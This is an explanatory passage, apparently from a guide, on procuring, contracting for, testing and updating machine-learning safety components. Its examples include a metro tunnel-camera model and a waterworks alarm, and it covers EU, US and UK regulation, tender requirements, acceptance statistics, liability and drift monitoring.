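The draft amendment of EN IEC 62443-4-2 would link security levels to the Cyber Resilience Act. CENELEC drafted it at the Commission's request so that the Commission can cite it as a harmonised standard under the Act, and an annex maps its requirements to the Act's. Once it is cited, a buyer who already asks for Part 4-2 certificates would get evidence of both security level and compliance with the Act from one assessment. SIST's catalogue lists a planned publication date of 8 August 2027, four months before the Act's remaining duties apply. If the date slips, suppliers will have to show compliance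 by other means.

Since the 2026 amendment, Article 42 of the AI Act treats a high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act as also meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only to the extent that the supplier's EU declaration of conformity covers them. This treatment doesn't extend to Article 15's accuracy or robustness requirements. A supplier of a learned component could probably follow the amended standard in full without testing any adversarial inputs, so the buyer should check that the declaration covers poisoning and adversarial inputs.

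### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies to products such as pumps, compressors and robots. It replaces the 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, according to the corrected timetable published by the consultancy IBF Solutions. Under Annex I, a third party must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. These could include a learned component that stops a compressor when someone comes too close.

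The law's wording leaves unclear whether a frozen model, whose behaviour came from machine learning but stopped evolving before the sale, needs outside assessment. A supplier could argue that it doesn't, so a buyer who wants an assessment should ask for it explicitly.

The Digital Omnibus left that entry unchanged but moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the AI requirements for machines will come through the Machinery Regulation itself. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from the French occupational-risk body, describes the regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission must add the detailed requirements in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028, so assessors will judge learned safety components without them for about 18 months. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal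 for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would separately amend the Machinery Regulation, but it concerns digitalisation and common specifications.

### The operator's supply chain

Most of these duties fall on suppliers, but NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, puts duties on operators. It covers larger firms in energy, rail, drinking water and chemicals, and each country implements it in its own law. *Regulatory Compliance*, the tracing document from EU-Rail, quotes the relevant articles. Operators must manage the security of their supply chain, taking into account each direct supplier's specific vulnerabilities, product quality and development procedures. Management must approve the measures and can be held liable for breaches. Operators must report a significant incident within 24 hours, follow up within 72 hours, and usually deliver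 a final report a month later. A country may also require them to use certified products.

The metro's direct supplier may be an integrator that bought the learned model from a second firm, which bought labelled training pictures from a third. Because the duty refers to the "direct supplier", the metro can meet it by examining the integrator's development procedures without learning anything about the pictures.

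EU-Rail traces the supplier article to one requirement, that a manufacturer warn the authorities within 24 hours of a severe security breach on its own premises. A break-in that altered the training data would trigger that duty, but a supplier that downloaded poisoned pictures from a public source would have nothing to report, because it would have suffered no breach.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

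The United States has no general counterpart to the AI Act for industrial equipment. Its main binding rule on purchasing is CIP-013, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose standards are mandatory for the bulk power grid. Grid companies must have a plan for supply-chain risk when they buy control systems whose loss would have a medium or high impact. The plan must cover how vendors report incidents and disclose vulnerabilities, how the company checks that software is genuine and intact, and how it controls vendors' remote access. Senior management must approve the plan at least every 15 months.

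CIP-013 regulates the buyer's process. Auditors check whether the company followed its plan, but the standard does not cover contract terms or the vendor's performance. A grid company could verify the signature on a learned controller, install it safely and comply, even if the controller performs badly in hot weather. The Transportation Security Administration sets binding cybersecurity rules for pipelines and major railways, but these concern the operators' own defences more than the products they choose. Most buyers of AI for operational technology have only voluntary guidance, such as CISA's principles and NIST's guide.

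Great Britain has no AI Act, but operators in energy, transport and water have security duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would let regulators designate critical suppliers and supervise them directly. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must also protect staff and the public from risks of their work so far as is reasonably practicable, and this covers risks from AI models as well as physical equipment. Machinery rules differ in Northern Ireland, where the Windsor Framework keeps some EU product rules in force. A 2026 Northern Ireland Assembly document connects the EU's Machinery Regulation to that framework. British suppliers who sell into the EU must meet the EU's rules.

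### What a compliant product leaves open

Suppose a supplier sells a water works a model that warns of dangerous drops in pressure. The supplier declares that the model catches 90% of them on the supplier's own test data, and explains why it considers that level appropriate. It documents its defences against poisoned data, assesses its own compliance and applies the CE mark. If its reasoning is sound, it has met Article 15. The water works still doesn't know whether 90% is enough for its own pipes, because that depends on how often dangerous drops occur and what else would detect them.

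The law also doesn't require a particular security level or specify which attacker the model must withstand, so two compliant models could differ greatly in how hard they are to fool. The supplier chooses the conditions under which it declares the model's accuracy, and these may not include the buyer's most difficult conditions, such as its dimmest tunnel or hottest week.

Compliance doesn't determine who pays when the model fails. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim compensation from the manufacturer. It doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so a metro operator with a wrecked train or a plant with a ruined batch has to rely mainly on its contract with the supplier.

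## What can a tender for a learned component ask for?

No law sets an error rate for a model, so a buyer gets only the accuracy, openness and compensation that its tender asks for. The most relevant official advice for writing the tender is the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies. The guidance is voluntary, so its recommendations bind a supplier only if the buyer copies them into the contract.

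### Is AI needed at all?

CISA tells owners to check first whether an established technology would meet the need. In its press release, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) advises them to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance includes a fictional example of a model that predicts failures of an industrial generator. Before choosing a technology, the owner defines success in writing as 30 days' warning of a failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, with data traffic below 80% of the network's capacity.

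The metro can do the same for its tunnel, where the main established alternative is a laser scanner. If a train may proceed only when the scanner and the tunnel-camera model both report "clear", the model is useful only if it finds people or objects that the scanner misses. Before writing the tender, staff can stage a few dozen hazards in front of a hired scanner, and if it finds them all, the metro doesn't need the model.

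### Demands on the supplier

The guidance lists things that owners should demand from vendors of OT products. In a tender for the tunnel-camera model, they might become:

- **Disclosure.** The supplier describes every AI function in the product, including any the metro didn't ask for.
- **Bill of materials.** The supplier lists what the product contains, how AI is built into it and where the models run.
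- **Notice of unsafe behaviour.** If the supplier learns that the model can give wrong advice or take a wrong action, it tells the metro.
- **Data use.** The contract states where tunnel pictures go, how they travel, who stores them and whether the supplier may train on them.
- **Operation on site.** The model works without a permanent connection to the internet or the supplier's cloud.
- **Off switch.** The metro decides when to disable the model, and the dispatcher and scanner carry on without it.

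The notice of unsafe behaviour covers failures that ordinary security reporting can miss. If another metro finds that the model overlooks people in dark clothing, the supplier could decide that it has no vulnerability to report, because nobody has broken into anything. The guidance gives no deadline for the notice, so a tender could require it within 24 hours of any confirmed missed detection inside the operating domain, at any customer's site.

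The guidance also says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because such models can be unreliable and make up plausible answers. It doesn't specify which other models this covers, but it can't mean all of them, because the same document describes small pre-trained models in controllers that help to maintain a safe state. A bidder might still offer a general-purpose model that describes pictures in words and use it to judge whether the track is clear. The metro can exclude this by requiring that no language model be used in producing the "clear" signal.

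### AMLAS: a safety case in six stages

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method, developed at the University of York, for building a safety case around a machine-learning component.

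| Stage | What the supplier does | What the metro can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Takes the safety requirements of the whole system and assigns a share to the model | Whether the argument takes the scanner and the dispatcher into account |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns that share into measurable limits on performance and robustness | Whether each limit follows from the hazard |
| 3. Data | Specifies and collects separate sets for development, internal tests and final verification | Whether every condition in the operating domain appears often enough |
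| 4. Learning | Records how it chose the model and its settings | Why the supplier released this version |
| 5. Verification | Tests or proves each requirement, independently of the developers | Who held the verification data, and the result for each requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model, tests it in the real system and logs its errors | Whether the tests used the metro's cameras and computer |

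The engineers of SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system described earlier, followed AMLAS, which according to Borg and colleagues produces 34 items of evidence. A bidder can't supply all of them for the tunnel, because much of the later stages depends on the site. The tender can instead ask for a finished safety case from an earlier installation and a plan for this one.

AMLAS does not set a minimum performance level. The acceptable risk has to come from the safety assessment of the whole system. In a sample requirement from Hawkins and colleagues, a component should identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and SMIRK's requirements use the same figure. A bidder who copied it could offer a tunnel model that overlooks seven people in a hundred. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a limit could be based on the performance of the existing system. To measure that,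 the metro could show its dispatchers recordings of staged encounters and count how many people they overlook.

To show how much labels matter, the guidance also cites a medical study in which a model made 30% fewer errors after the same three specialists settled disputed labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. A tender can therefore ask how the people who labelled the pictures resolved their disagreements.

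AMLAS is mainly for models trained in advance on labelled examples, so it fits the tunnel-camera model better than a plant controller that learned by trial and error. Hawkins and colleagues expect its parts on requirements and data to help with such controllers too. AMLAS covers security requirements only where they affect safety, so the metro should state that a printed pattern that hides a person is a safety matter.

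The method does not entitle the buyer to see the evidence, so a supplier could hand over the argument and withhold the pictures, training settings and weights as trade secrets. The metro can accept this if an independent assessor inspects them under a confidentiality agreement, but it should reject a bid that withholds test results.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes CISA as saying in 2023 that such lists should also cover AI models and their data. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials, in seven groups: the document itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security properties and its performance figures.

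For the tunnel-camera model, the entries on models and datasets are the most useful. For the model, the list gives a hash, known weaknesses, and lineage, meaning any earlier model the supplier adapted. Lineage matters because a backdoor can survive retraining. For each dataset, the list gives a hash, the origin of the data, and how it was collected and labelled. If someone later finds poisoned pictures in a public collection, the metro can look up whether its model was trained on them.

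The metro can't learn from the list whether the model works. The working group says a bill of materials isn't sufficient and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. The group considered adding an entry for how much an AI system decides by itself, but left it out.

The working group calls its elements "not mandatory", and the French security agency expects changes, according to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). WaterISAC passed the document on to water utilities in *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026), so some buyers outside the software industry already know of it. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued in July, covers all software, including AI, but excludes AI-specific entries. A supplier who cites only the July document can therefore omit the training data, so the tender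 should cite both.

A supplier may also enter "unknown", for example for the hash of a file it can't access. The metro should say in the tender which entries can't be unknown, including the hash of the model and the origin of its training data.

Trade secrets are less of an obstacle here, because a hash reveals nothing about the contents of a file. A supplier that won't hand over its pictures can still publish their hash and deposit a sealed copy with a third party. After an accident, an investigator can open the copy and use the hash to confirm that it is the dataset the supplier declared.

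### The EU model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are ready-made contract terms that follow the AI Act. They are a working document, and the Commission says they don't represent its official position. The tunnel-camera model is probably not high-risk in law, and European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also offers a lighter version for such systems. A metro can still choose the full version, which gives the buyer several useful rights:

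- The supplier tests the system in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks, against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand (Article 2).
- The system records events automatically, and an optional clause gives the buyer live access to the logs (Article 5).
- A person can halt the system in a safe state (Article 7).
- The buyer can audit the supplier once a year and in connection with any substantial modification, including interviews with staff and visits to its premises (Article 20).

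The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach. A supplier that doesn't repair the defects by the deadline in the audit report is in default.

The clauses allow the supplier to withhold some material. The supplier must hand over its datasets on request unless they are exempted in an annex, which has a yes-or-no box for each dataset. The clauses mention source code only in an optional article on explaining decisions to the people affected. The article on data is also written as if the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the datasets, but an integrator reselling a finished model may not.

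Two other provisions need changing for a safety function. The clauses let the supplier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the metro should give that judgement to its independent safety assessor. The article on accuracy refers to an annex that the buyer has to fill in, and Sanchez-Graells calls the article "an empty shell" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. The template also gives no method for finding the right error rate, although the Commission could hardly have known the right rate for every purchase. Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* reports that the clauses don't cover acceptance or liability either.

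### A draft for the tunnel-camera model

The table below is a starting point for the tender's core technical requirements. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes that a train proceeds only if the scanner also reports "clear".

| Requirement | Evidence at bid | Acceptance test | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security level:** SL-C (3,3,3,3,3,3,2) or equivalent, for the model and its computer together | Part 4-2 certificate or itemised comparison; Part 4-1 certificate for the supplier | White-box penetration test of the installed system | Whether the model's answers are right |
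| **Operating domain:** works within every stated limit and reports "not clear" outside them | Statement for each limit, with any exceptions | Staged scenes just inside and just outside each limit | Most combinations of three or more conditions |
| **Data:** bill of materials for models and datasets; minimum number of pictures for each rare condition | The bill, with hashes and counts | Assessor recomputes the hashes and checks a random sample of labels | That nobody poisoned the data and the model learned no unwanted rule |
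| **Missed detections:** at most 1 person in 100, separately for standing adults, children and people lying down | Results from an earlier site, with the number of encounters | At most one miss in 473 staged encounters for each group | Much lower miss rates; how real trespassers behave |
| **False alarms:** at most 1 in 200 checks, with the same settings | A declared rate, which becomes a term of the contract | 30 days beside the live system, without control of the signals | Rates in other seasons |
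| **Robustness:** the same miss limit for poor pictures that dispatchers can still read, and for people holding printed patterns | Results of the supplier's own attacks on the model | Independent testers get a copy of the model and ten working days to design patterns, then film them in the tunnel | Resistance to longer or cleverer attacks; absence of backdoors |
| **Fallback:** "not clear" if pictures stop or arrive late; works offline; metro can switch the model off | Design drawings and a list of failure states | Testers pull cables, cover lenses and cut the internet link | A wrong "clear" from a good picture triggers no fallback |
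| **Logging:** picture, score, settings, model hash and time for every check | Sample log | Testers reconstruct staged encounters from the log alone | Misses that nobody noticed |

The tender asks for the security level worked out earlier for the analysis zone, but raises confidentiality from 1 to 3 to protect the weights. Testers still get a copy of the weights for the robustness test, because weights sometimes leak. The metro can relax this test if it is confident that the weights will stay secret, but it should record that assumption in the security risk assessment.

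Following CISA, the log should also record the model under its own identity, separate from any person's account or ordinary machine account, so that an investigator can tell whether the model or a dispatcher blocked a train.

The figure of 473 comes from a choice about fairness. Three hundred encounters without a miss would also show, with 95% confidence, that the model misses at most 1% of people. But a good model that misses only 0.1% would fail that test about 26% of the time, and with three groups to pass it would fail 59% of the time. If the metro allows one miss, the number of encounters $n$ has to satisfy

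$$0.99^{n} + n \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{\,n-1} \le 0.05$$

and the smallest such $n$ is 473. The same good model then fails at least one of the three groups only 23% of the time. In return, the metro has to stage 1,419 encounters instead of 900. At ten minutes each and four hours of closure a night, that takes about two months.

The 1% limit is acceptable only because of the scanner. If the metro later wanted the model to override the scanner, it would need the much longer tests worked out earlier for each SIL. The test also uses child-sized dummies, and the model may respond differently to them than to real children.

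### A paid trial on the buyer's recordings

A model that processes camera images doesn't affect what happens in front of the camera, so the metro can record staged encounters once and run every bidder's model on the recordings. The metro has to choose the cameras first, because a model can behave differently with another type of camera.

The metro could give each shortlisted bidder a fixed fee and the same sample of tunnel pictures. Each bidder adapts its model and submits it as a frozen file with its settings. The metro or a hired laboratory then runs the file once on recordings that no bidder has seen. The laboratory can keep the files on a sealed computer and delete them afterwards to protect the suppliers' secrets. Without a fee, small suppliers may stay away, and those that take part will spend little effort adapting their models.

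The sample and the hidden recordings should come from different nights and, if possible, different stations. Otherwise the sample may include one picture of a crouching man and the test the next picture of the same man. Bidders should also get only one attempt at the hidden recordings. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who can see the verification data tend to work around particular samples in it instead of solving the general problem.

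A trial with several bidders also makes it more likely that a bad model passes by luck. A model that misses exactly 1% of people has a 5% chance of passing the test of 473 encounters. With five such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The metro therefore needs fresh recordings for the acceptance test after the award.

A system that does well on recordings may still fail once installed, because its network is slow or its cameras are badly aimed. CISA recommends testing first on separate equipment, then in realistic trials with real hardware, and only then in production. For the tunnel, the last step would be the 30 days of running beside the live system.

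### Scoring the bids

If safety is scored alongside price, a bidder can offset missed detections with a low price. The metro should therefore make the limit on missed detections a minimum requirement and compare only the bids that meet it. EU procurement law requires the metro to announce the criteria and their weights in advance.

False alarms can go into the price, because each one has a cost that the metro can estimate. If $P$ is the bid, $Y$ the contract's length in years, $n$ the number of checks a year, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $c$ the cost of one needless stop, the metro can compare

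$$P_{\text{eval}} = P + Y n f c$$

Ten checks an hour make 87,600 a year. Suppose each stop costs €500 and the contract lasts ten years. With the cost of stops included, a €3 million bid with stops on 0.1% of checks has an evaluated price of €3.44 million. It beats a €2 million bid with stops on 0.4% of checks, which comes to €3.75 million.

The formula leaves out how false alarms affect dispatchers. CISA advises owners to compare false alarms with the number of real events. In the earlier example, a person is on the track at one check in 10,000, or about nine times a year. Even at the better rate of 0.1%, the model would raise 88 false alarms a year, so roughly nine alarms in ten would be false. Dispatchers may stop taking the alarms seriously, which is a good reason to set $c$ higher than the cost of the delay.

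Any supplier can reduce false alarms by making the model less sensitive, but it will then miss more people. The trial must therefore measure both rates with the same settings, and the contract should specify those settings.

The metro could also award points for letting the assessor inspect the training data and for a bill of materials with few unknown entries, rather than demanding every dataset. A supplier could then keep its secrets, but a more open competitor would have an advantage.

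### Buying what nobody can yet specify

The draft assumes that the metro already knows what it wants and that somebody sells it. Directive 2014/25/EU, the procurement law for utilities and transport operators, has procedures for cases where either assumption is false.

In a competitive dialogue, the buyer publishes its needs, discusses possible solutions with selected bidders, and then asks for final tenders. This suits a metro operator that knows which hazards it must control but not whether to combine the model with a scanner, a barrier or lower speeds. The buyer must not share one bidder's confidential ideas with the others without consent, so it may be unable to write the best solution into a common specification.

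An innovation partnership is for products that the market doesn't offer. The buyer pays one or more partners to develop the product in phases with intermediate targets, and can end the partnership after any phase. If the result meets the performance level and maximum cost agreed with the partners, the buyer can purchase it without a new tender. A regional railway that needs obstacle detection on open track might pay three partners to develop it using recordings, keep two for trials on one line, and equip its fleet only if one of them succeeds. This procedure gives the railway more time to settle the required error rate, but the railway still has to set one because the partners need a performance level to aim at.

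In most of the UK, the Procurement Act 2023 has replaced such named procedures with a "competitive flexible procedure". The buyer designs it and can include a dialogue, a trial or development phases.

### Who bears the risk of failure?

The European Commission's model clauses are little help with accidents. The supplier's indemnity covers claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights, but not claims from a train hitting someone. The metro also can't transfer its own duties towards passengers and staff by contract.

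A workable division makes each party responsible for the failures it can prevent. The supplier is responsible if the model breaks its declared limits inside the operating domain. The integrator is responsible for late images, incorrect connections and a fallback that doesn't work. The metro operator is responsible for the accuracy of its site description, for keeping the cameras clean and correctly aimed, and for any use of the model outside the operating domain.

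Some failures fit none of these descriptions. For example, the model might miss a crouching person in dim light and dust, when each condition was within its limit but nobody had tested all three together. The supplier will say that the model passed every agreed test, and the metro will say that the person was inside the domain. The contract should settle in advance who is responsible, for instance by making the supplier responsible for everything inside the domain, tested or not. Bidders will charge for that, and the metro can judge from their prices how far they trust their own models.

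A supplier with a €3 million contract may be unable to pay for a wrecked train, even if the contract makes its liability unlimited. A liability cap backed by insurance, with part of the price held back for a year of operation, gives the metro money it can collect. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic terms on accuracy or transparency can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that even a strict contract is no failsafe.

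Penalties can also make the model less safe. If the supplier pays €500 for each false alarm but nothing for missing a person, which often goes unnoticed, it saves money by making the model less cautious. The metro should therefore control the model's settings itself and pay someone to check a random sample of the pictures the model marked "clear" every month.

A guarantee can cover only what the metro operator tested, which is one file with one set of settings. The contract should identify that file by its hash, so that after an accident both sides can check whether the model in use was the one that passed the tests.

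## What happens when the model has to be changed?

A contract can tie the supplier's guarantee to one frozen model file, but the tunnel or plant where the model runs keeps changing. As operating conditions move away from the training data, the model becomes less accurate even though its hash still matches, which is called drift. CISA lists drift among the risks of AI in OT and names changes to a production process as one cause. A metro might replace its yellow lamps with white ones or give maintenance crews darker jackets. In a chemical plant, deposits build up in the heat exchanger.

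Cameras also wear out or are discontinued, and a model can behave differently with a different type. The operating system, graphics driver and libraries around the model need security patches, and a new driver can alter rounding enough to change the result for a borderline picture from "not clear" to "clear". The model itself can also be vulnerable. If someone publishes a printed pattern that hides people from this detector, the supplier has no faulty line of code to correct and will probably have to retrain the model.

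Security practice is to fix a known weakness quickly, because attackers can exploit it until it is fixed. But safety approval applies to a fixed configuration, and retraining resets the count of failure-free hours to zero. CISA advises owners to keep refining models with new plant data and to keep validating them against strict safety rules, but doesn't explain how a system can stay certified when its model changes.

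### Better on average, worse on some pictures

A retrained model can lose cases that the old one handled. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls each such case a negative flip and measures their share of the $N$ test examples:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{old model right on } i \text{ and new model wrong on } i\right]$$

In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) replaced each of seven published image classifiers, all built to resist adversarial inputs, with each of the others. The test images were only 32 by 32 pixels and fell into ten classes. The table shows three of the replacements. "Under attack" means the researchers searched for small pixel changes that would fool each model.

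| Replacement | Errors, old → new | Newly wrong | Errors under attack, old → new | Newly fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 by model 5 | 12.97% → 12.89% | 4.09% | 44.15% → 40.65% | 5.40% |
| Model 3 by model 5 | 14.66% → 12.89% | 3.34% | 41.55% → 40.65% | 6.30% |
| Model 3 by model 7 | 14.66% → 10.31% | 1.66% | 41.55% → 36.70% | 4.15% |

In the second row, the new model fixed about 51 errors per 1,000 pictures and introduced about 33. In the first row, the overall error rate hardly changed, although the new model got 4% of the pictures wrong that the old one had got right (negative flips). These rows compare different published models, so they may overstate the effect of retraining one model on more data. But *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on old and new data together also produces many negative flips.

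Suppliers can train the new model to imitate the old one on inputs the old one classified correctly. In one of the replacements Angioni and colleagues tested, this cut the share of pictures that only the new model got wrong from 3.27% to 1.12%, but the error rate under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. Their own method mostly avoided that rise, but on average it lowered the share of pictures on which attacks fooled only the new model by just 0.18 percentage points. A buyer therefore has to repeat the adversarial tests after an update, even one meant only to improve accuracy.

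*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another approach, which keeps the old model running and combines its answers with the new model's. In the tunnel, the system could report "not clear" whenever either model does. After an update, it would then still catch any person the old model would have caught in the same picture. But it would also raise the false alarms of both models, and the metro would have to maintain both.

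The metro can also look for negative flips cheaply by replaying the 1,419 staged encounters from its acceptance test. If the new model misses one in 200 of the people the old one found, the replay has a more than 99.9% chance of revealing at least one of these misses. The supplier must not train on the recordings, and the metro should add new ones each time, because every replay gives the supplier some information about what the set contains.

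### What the British rules mean for a neural network

The Department for Transport's rolling-stock guidance requires new security tests after major updates, configuration changes or the discovery of new vulnerabilities. The triggers it lists include changes to authentication, data flows, network interfaces, firmware and software components, and any change that could alter the system's security posture. Model weights aren't listed, but the last trigger should cover them, since Angioni and colleagues found that 2 to 6% of pictures became newly vulnerable even when the replacement model was more robust overall. A supplier could still argue that retraining for accuracy isn't a security change, so a tender should list retraining as a trigger, along with any change to the alarm threshold.

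When a security update conflicts with safety certification, a Change Control Board decides whether to approve the update, require mitigation or defer it. The customer chairs the board, which also includes representatives of the supplier, the maintainer, the leasing company that owns the trains, the safety assessor and, where applicable, the operator. No security update that affects a safety-related function may go live without the board's approval. This requirement would cover a driver patch on a computer that runs a safety-related model.

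Board members can ask which lines changed in a conventional patch. A retrained network may differ in every weight, so a list of changes would be useless to them, and they need replay results for each group of people instead. The guidance sets no deadline for the board's decision, but a metro could add one. For example, it could require that the model be switched off if the board hasn't decided within 14 days of learning of a serious weakness, with the scanner and dispatcher continuing without it.

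The guidance's default 40-year service life and its five years' notice before software support ends are harder to apply to a neural network than to conventional software. A door program may run unchanged for decades if the operator can find spare computers, while a network that needs retraining every two years would go through about 20 versions in 40 years. Five years is long enough to collect new pictures and hold another tender, but a supplier that builds on open-source libraries may get no such notice from their maintainers. "Support" also needs a definition, because a supplier could patch the surrounding software for 40 years without ever retraining the model.

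### When a change makes a new product

Where the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, as they would for a waterworks' pressure alarm, the legal test is whether a change is a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. A waterworks that retrains the alarm on its own records may be making a substantial modification, and so become the alarm's provider.

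CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, shows how unclear the boundary is. Retraining on new data of the same kind could fall on either side. So could lowering a cut-off in the vendor's settings screen, which alters the system's risks without changing its code or training data. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines in June 2026.

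EU product guidance lets manufacturers skip tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This saves a lot of work when a program is made of separate modules, but nobody can say in advance which behaviour of a network will be unaffected by retraining.

Updating one system can also cause problems in another that nobody changed. In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor updates a hospital's risk score within its declared plan, and other vendors' systems that use the score may then receive inputs outside the range their makers validated. The same could happen if a waterworks retrained a demand forecast that a learned pump controller uses.

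CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, but suggests a periodic check on whether small changes have added up to a substantial one. Buyers need that check even if the law doesn't require it. Ten updates that each raise the miss rate by 0.1 percentage points would take it from 1% to 2%, so the metro should compare every version with the one it first accepted as well as with the previous one.

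The exemption for models already on the market depends on a separate test of whether the design has changed significantly. It isn't obvious whether new weights in the same network count as a new design, so a cautious supplier may put off retraining.

### Changing a public contract

Procurement law limits what the two sides can agree after the award. Article 89 of Directive 2014/25/EU forbids substantial changes to a contract without a new tender. A change is substantial if, for example, including it in the original tender would have let other bidders in or led the buyer to accept a different bid. Suppose the retrained model can't meet the 1% limit on missed people and the metro agrees to 2%. A losing bidder that could have offered 2% at a lower price would have good grounds to complain.

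For supplies and services, the Directive also allows small changes without a new tender if their total value stays below both the EU's tender threshold and 10% of the original price. On a €3 million contract, all such changes together can total at most €300,000, which may not cover many rounds of retraining and testing.

It is safer to include a review clause in the original tender. The Directive allows changes under such a clause whatever their value, provided the clause is clear, precise and unequivocal and doesn't permit changes to the overall nature of the contract. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 similarly allows changes that the contract and the tender notice unambiguously provided for. The metro can therefore ask bidders for a price per retraining, the events that trigger one and the tests that follow, and compare these prices when it scores the bids.

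### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for data collection, retraining, testing and release, and a risk assessment. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can release changes that follow the plan without a new submission.

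The AI Act's exception for planned changes will bring a similar idea to water, gas, heating and electricity, but providers in those sectors do their own assessments, so no regulator has to approve the plan. An older US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a plant operator make a change without prior approval if it meets set criteria, such as causing no more than a minimal increase in how often accidents happen. EU main-line railways judge each change by its possible consequences, novelty and complexity, whether staff can monitor and reverse it, and its combined effect with other recent small changes. Neither the nuclear nor the railway rule was written for trained models.

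A metro can write its own plan into the contract. The limits in this draft are invented.

| Change | Approved in advance if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Patch to a driver or library, same weights | A replay of 10,000 stored pictures changes no decision | Board decides |
| Retraining on new pictures, same network design and operating domain | At most 2 newly missed people in the 1,419 replayed encounters; at most 1 miss in 473 fresh ones, split across the groups; 30-day silent trial | Board decides |
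| New camera type, new network design or wider operating domain | Never | Full acceptance test |

The 473 fresh encounters take about 20 nights of four-hour closures, compared with two months for the full test. They show less about each group separately, so the plan also needs the replays. The Department for Transport's guidance doesn't say whether its board may approve a class of updates or must approve each one, so a train buyer should settle that in the contract.

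### How late drift shows

In the earlier example, a person is on the track about nine times a year. If drift raised the miss rate from 1% to 10%, the model would miss about one person every 14 months, and the log would record the track as clear. Staff can get some evidence of drift by checking every picture where the scanner raised an alarm and the model didn't, but with so few people on the track, collecting enough takes years.

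Staged encounters reveal a rise in the miss rate faster. Suppose the metro stages 24 in one closure each month and investigates if the model misses two or more. At a 10% miss rate, this would trigger an investigation in 71% of months, so staff would probably notice the problem within two months. At the permitted 1%, chance alone would trigger one about every three and a half years. If the miss rate rose only to 2%, an investigation would take about a year on average to trigger.

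Indirect signs appear sooner. The camera takes 240 pictures a day, nearly all of an empty tunnel, and a shift in their brightness or in the model's average score could show up within a day of a lamp change. CISA suggests statistical process control, which flags values outside their usual range. A flagged value shows that conditions have changed but not whether the model now misses more people, so it should prompt a round of staged encounters, as should planned changes such as new lamps.

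Drift is easier to catch in the plant controller because engineers can compare predicted with measured pressure every minute. They can also count how often the safety layer intervenes.

The log for the tunnel model should also record the driver and library versions, the light and dust readings, and the scanner's result. The Department for Transport recommends keeping monitoring data for at least 12 to 24 months. With two years of data, staff can compare one January with the next and tell model drift from seasonal changes. CISA also recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and the metro should choose them before the model's performance first declines.

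### Silent trials and the way back

In a silent trial, the new model processes live inputs alongside the old one, but its outputs control nothing. Each tunnel model would make 7,200 checks in 30 days. If they disagreed on 0.5% of them, staff would have 36 pictures to review. The trial is good at finding false alarms, late answers and installation faults. It is a poor test of whether the new model misses people, since fewer than one person would be on the track in an average month, and it can't reveal a mistake that both models make.

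During a silent trial, the new controller only proposes commands while the old one runs the plant, so the vessel's conditions reflect the old controller's commands. Engineers can reject absurd proposals, but they can't see what would happen if the plant followed the new controller's commands. After the silent trial, the new controller therefore needs short live runs behind the safety layer.

The AI Act may apply to the trial itself. Testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions before sale requires a test plan, registration and supervision by the authorities, among other safeguards. CERRE notes that testing an update in a running service could count either as development or as use of the modified system. A silent trial is easier to justify as development because nobody acts on its results, but a waterworks should ask its authority before starting one.

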